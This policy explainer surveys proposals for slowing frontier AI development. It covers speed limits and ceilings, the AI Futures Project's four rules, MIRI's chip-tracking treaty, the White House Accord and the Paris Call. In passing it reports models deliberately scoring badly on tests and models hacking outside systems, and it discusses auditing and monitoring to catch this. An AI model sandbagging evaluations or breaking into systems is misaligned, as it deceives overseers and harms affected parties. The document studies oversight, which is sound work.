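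A shared pause doesn't cancel the rival's faster growth in hardware, though, and after a pause of more than a year the rival would restart ahead. Under a speed limit that makes each developer take two years over the growth it would otherwise manage in one, the rival draws level after two years instead of one. If there is instead a ceiling, and nobody may train a model with more than 6 units, the careful developer reaches it in about four months and the rival in six, and from then on they are level. If the ceiling ends after two years and both have kept buying chips, the rival restarts with 48 units against 36. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, while a follower with more chips should prefer a ceiling.

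### When to start, and what to measure

An agreement to slow down needs a trigger, something measurable to limit, a way to verify compliance, and a plan for dealing with those who don't join.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to start pacing aggressively at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group's members have median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile. Starting early gives regulators practice and sets a precedent, but it may use up part of the American lead over China while models are still fairly weak. Waiting is also risky, because people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it passes more dangerous ones.

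Choosing what to measure is just as awkward, because everyone wants to limit risk and no instrument measures it. Inspectors can count chips, but the number of chips is only loosely related to danger. Test scores are more closely related, but a company can train its model to do badly on the tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

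### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about timing to sign.

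Pachocki called in September for mandated safety bars, which are minimum standards for developers. A bar slows a developer only while its safety work falls short, so unlike a fixed speed limit, it rewards good safety work. But somebody has to judge whether a model clears the bar, and Bostrom warns that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability.

That same month, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and the evaluators would confirm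 that they had.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would control the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

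### Four rules for American companies

AI Futures Project is more specific about what a government could require. It sets out four rules, with tentative figures:

- A temporary pause, in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers.
- Minimum compute shares, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes.
- A waiting period, under which companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
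- A maximum level of risk for each company, based on estimates by outside assessors.

It would begin with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, and later replace it with either the compute shares or the waiting period. The risk limit would come last because it needs the most preparation.

The compute shares would leave 5 percent of compute for improving capability. For a company that now uses half its chips for research and training, that is a tenth of the present amount. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would raise capability as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective amount would be about a fifth of the present one.

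The company has to publish the safety research because regulators can't reliably tell safety work from capability work. If a company used this compute to make its models stronger, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. But a company may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, and the research will then apply less to its latest models. The proposal would therefore start with a 5 percent share and allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design.

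A company could also get around the shares by selling access to a friendly customer, which would use the model to produce training data and send it back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement by keeping a new model from helping to build its successor for nine months. If AI speeds up research only slightly, the wait would have little effect, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object. The wait would also let the public use a model before its developer used it for research, the reverse of what happened with Mythos Preview. Nine months is far longer than the 14 days that Anthropic plans to wait, or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for the industry.

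The group prefers the risk limit if a government can run it well. Under this limit, a company could gain room to advance by choosing a safer design, such as one that keeps the model's reasoning readable. As an example, the group assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent risk, as Gan did, and guesses that the United States could reduce the risk to around 40 percent while staying ahead of China. It translates this into roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

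A monthly limit on risk would have to become stricter as the takeoff lengthened, because the risk accumulates. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 percent a month, the total reaches 40 percent after 17 months and 60 percent after 30. Without a stricter limit, slowing the takeoff would add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

### A treaty that tracks chips

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives limits for training, measured in arithmetic operations:

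| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Developer must report the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Post-training above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are very low by current standards. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023, so the ban starts at less than a tenth of that.

Signatories would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and five years to reach the banned level. A small hidden cluster could therefore do little harm at first.

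Better methods would gradually undermine the limits. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, the historical rate for image recognition, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve as much as one of nearly 10²⁶ today. The draft would let an international technical body tighten the thresholds and would require signatories to restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. The restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than limits on data centers, because a person can work on an algorithm with very little equipment.

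Chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The technical body would monitor this supply chain, approve sales, and check how the chips in each facility are used. Either country could request an inspection at short notice. However, a council of the two countries must approve these inspections unanimously, which seems to let each country block inspections of its own sites. Both would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies for independent checks, which the draft commits them to running.

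Signatories could use trade restrictions and sanctions, and as a last resort targeted cyber or military attacks, against countries or groups that stay outside the agreement and try to build superintelligence. A signatory that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and the others may use that time to make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

The three most detailed plans compare as follows:

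| | Amodei | AI Futures Project | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies in democracies, then other countries | US companies, then other countries | United States and China, then other countries |
| What they limit | Rate of unchecked progress | Compute shares, research use of new models, or risk | Training runs, chip clusters and some research |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators | Outside auditors inside the companies | International body and both countries' inspectors |
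| Answer to outsiders | Keep export controls on chips | Speed up again if China gets close | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

MIRI's plan sacrifices much more than the others because it gives up the benefits of stronger general-purpose models indefinitely. That makes sense if, as MIRI believes, superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Amodei thinks careful developers can build such systems safely, and if he is right, a slower pace is enough.

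### What companies and governments have signed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

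1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Unlike most existing laws, the Accord covers training as well as release. But it contains no speed limit, ceiling or trigger, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

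People who welcomed the Accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. On the day it was signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them, so the fourth layer could be useful even without a law behind it.

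The Accord's outside audits are weaker protection than they sound. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may do them, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only some of them. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would profit from stricter rules.

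Also in September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei applauded the move. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It would not limit what either country builds, but MIRI expects communication channels to come well before any binding limits. MIRI suggests that the two governments next tell each other about major training runs in advance and test ways of checking each other's claims.

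The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised ways to shut systems down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document was too weak.

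The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. This is a problem for shared limits, because a limit that left out both leading countries and Google would not stop the race. Google and Meta did sign the White House Accord, so they may object more to making safety promises in Paris than to the promises themselves.

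### Objections to a shared slowdown

Competition law is an obstacle to a private deal because it generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, which usually hurts customers. An agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like a cartel even if they signed it for safety. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The simplest solution is for the government to impose the limit itself. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do so now with little preparation, though some versions might need Congress. Companies can also act separately, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run, but the others don't have to follow.

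China is a harder problem. Estimates of how long the United States could slow down alone depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distill or algorithms to copy. The best Chinese model trails by only 93 days on public benchmarks, and if that is the better measure, the United States would have less time.

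The group also argues that racing may not keep China behind. American companies can't yet protect their weights from the most capable states, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead later, but only if security improves faster than the attackers do.

An agreement's appeal to Beijing depends on its form. A speed limit would keep China in second place for longer, and export controls on chips would make it harder for China to catch up at all. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls, so China would have to accept both the limit and the controls. The Chinese commentators who objected to fixing today's ranking in law would object to this too. China would be more likely to accept a ceiling that applied equally to both countries, but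 American companies would have to give up their lead.

A country or company could also cheat with hidden chips, which AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". Hidden chips matter more when a limit is strict. If an agreement lets each developer use 5 percent of its compute to improve capability, a developer with hidden chips equal to another 5 percent can double its research. If the agreement allowed 50 percent, the same chips would add only a tenth. A strict limit therefore needs much better verification than a loose one. Governments would also have to start tracking chips before they agreed on a limit, because unrecorded chips will be hard to find afterwards.

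Critics also suspect that the leading companies will write rules that suit themselves. A new company with no customers, for example, could not devote 70 percent of its compute to serving them. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft asks for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about putting the most dangerous capabilities off limits. It wants governments to start from practices the industry has already developed, while keeping authority over the requirements. Starting from industry practices would save time, but also let the largest companies shape the tests they have to pass.

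One protection is to apply the rules only to the largest developers, so that small ones don't bear the burden. Another is to base the rules on numbers that leave little room for judgment. AI Futures Project notes that a compute rule treats all frontier companies alike, while a government could use subjective risk ratings to punish a company it dislikes. Calls for a slowdown come from the public as well as from companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

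Finally, the extra time might do little good. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to control stronger ones. He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the danger.

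Developers may still spend the time gained from shared limits on something other than safety. During a pause, they could collect data and improve their methods for the next training run. They would also have more chips when the pause ended, so they could then advance very fast. AI Futures Project worries most about this happening after a long international agreement collapses. It also admits that fixed compute shares gain most of their time while models are relatively weak, though time would be worth more later, when the risk is higher and models can help with safety research. A required share for safety research addresses part of the problem, but a company can meet it with work that is easy to publish and doesn't make its models much safer.

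### How to check a limit without giving away the methods

A developer can't prove that it is keeping to a limit without disclosing something, so any agreement restricts how much it can keep secret. How much it must disclose depends on what the agreement limits:

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors need to see |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Data centers and records of chip sales |
| Share of compute for each purpose | What the chips are doing |
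| Use of new models in research | What employees ask the models to do |
| Capability | Unreleased models |
| Risk | Nearly everything, including training methods |

The rules that come closest to limiting danger therefore require developers to reveal the most. A developer that leads only because of its methods, like the careful one in the one-year example, could fairly easily agree to have its chips counted, but it would take a serious risk by explaining its training to inspectors from its rival's country.

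Confidential inspection is the usual answer. MIRI's draft would give inspectors supervised, recorded access to a developer's data, in person at a secure site. The technical body would keep the details of its model tests secret unless disclosure was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI proposes that developers send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, and report important changes within four business days. The government would then know about a sudden acceleration long before the developer released a model.

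Technical tools could reduce how much people have to see. Chips exchange far more data with each other when training a large model than when answering customers' questions, so devices on a data center's network could help show which is happening without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold. AI Futures Project also suggests using AI auditors, because their operators can erase everything the auditors have seen once they have reported. With AI auditors, though, each side would have to trust a model that somebody else may have trained.

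AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies are enough for a domestic rule, but that an agreement with China needs stronger hardware checks, which engineers still have to develop. It also suggests that openness about methods would be easier to accept as part of an international deal than if the United States did it alone. A rival can't fully use a stolen method while a shared limit holds, but it will still know the method if the limit collapses. A careful developer with fewer chips therefore has good reason to prefer a limit that inspectors can check by examining its hardware.
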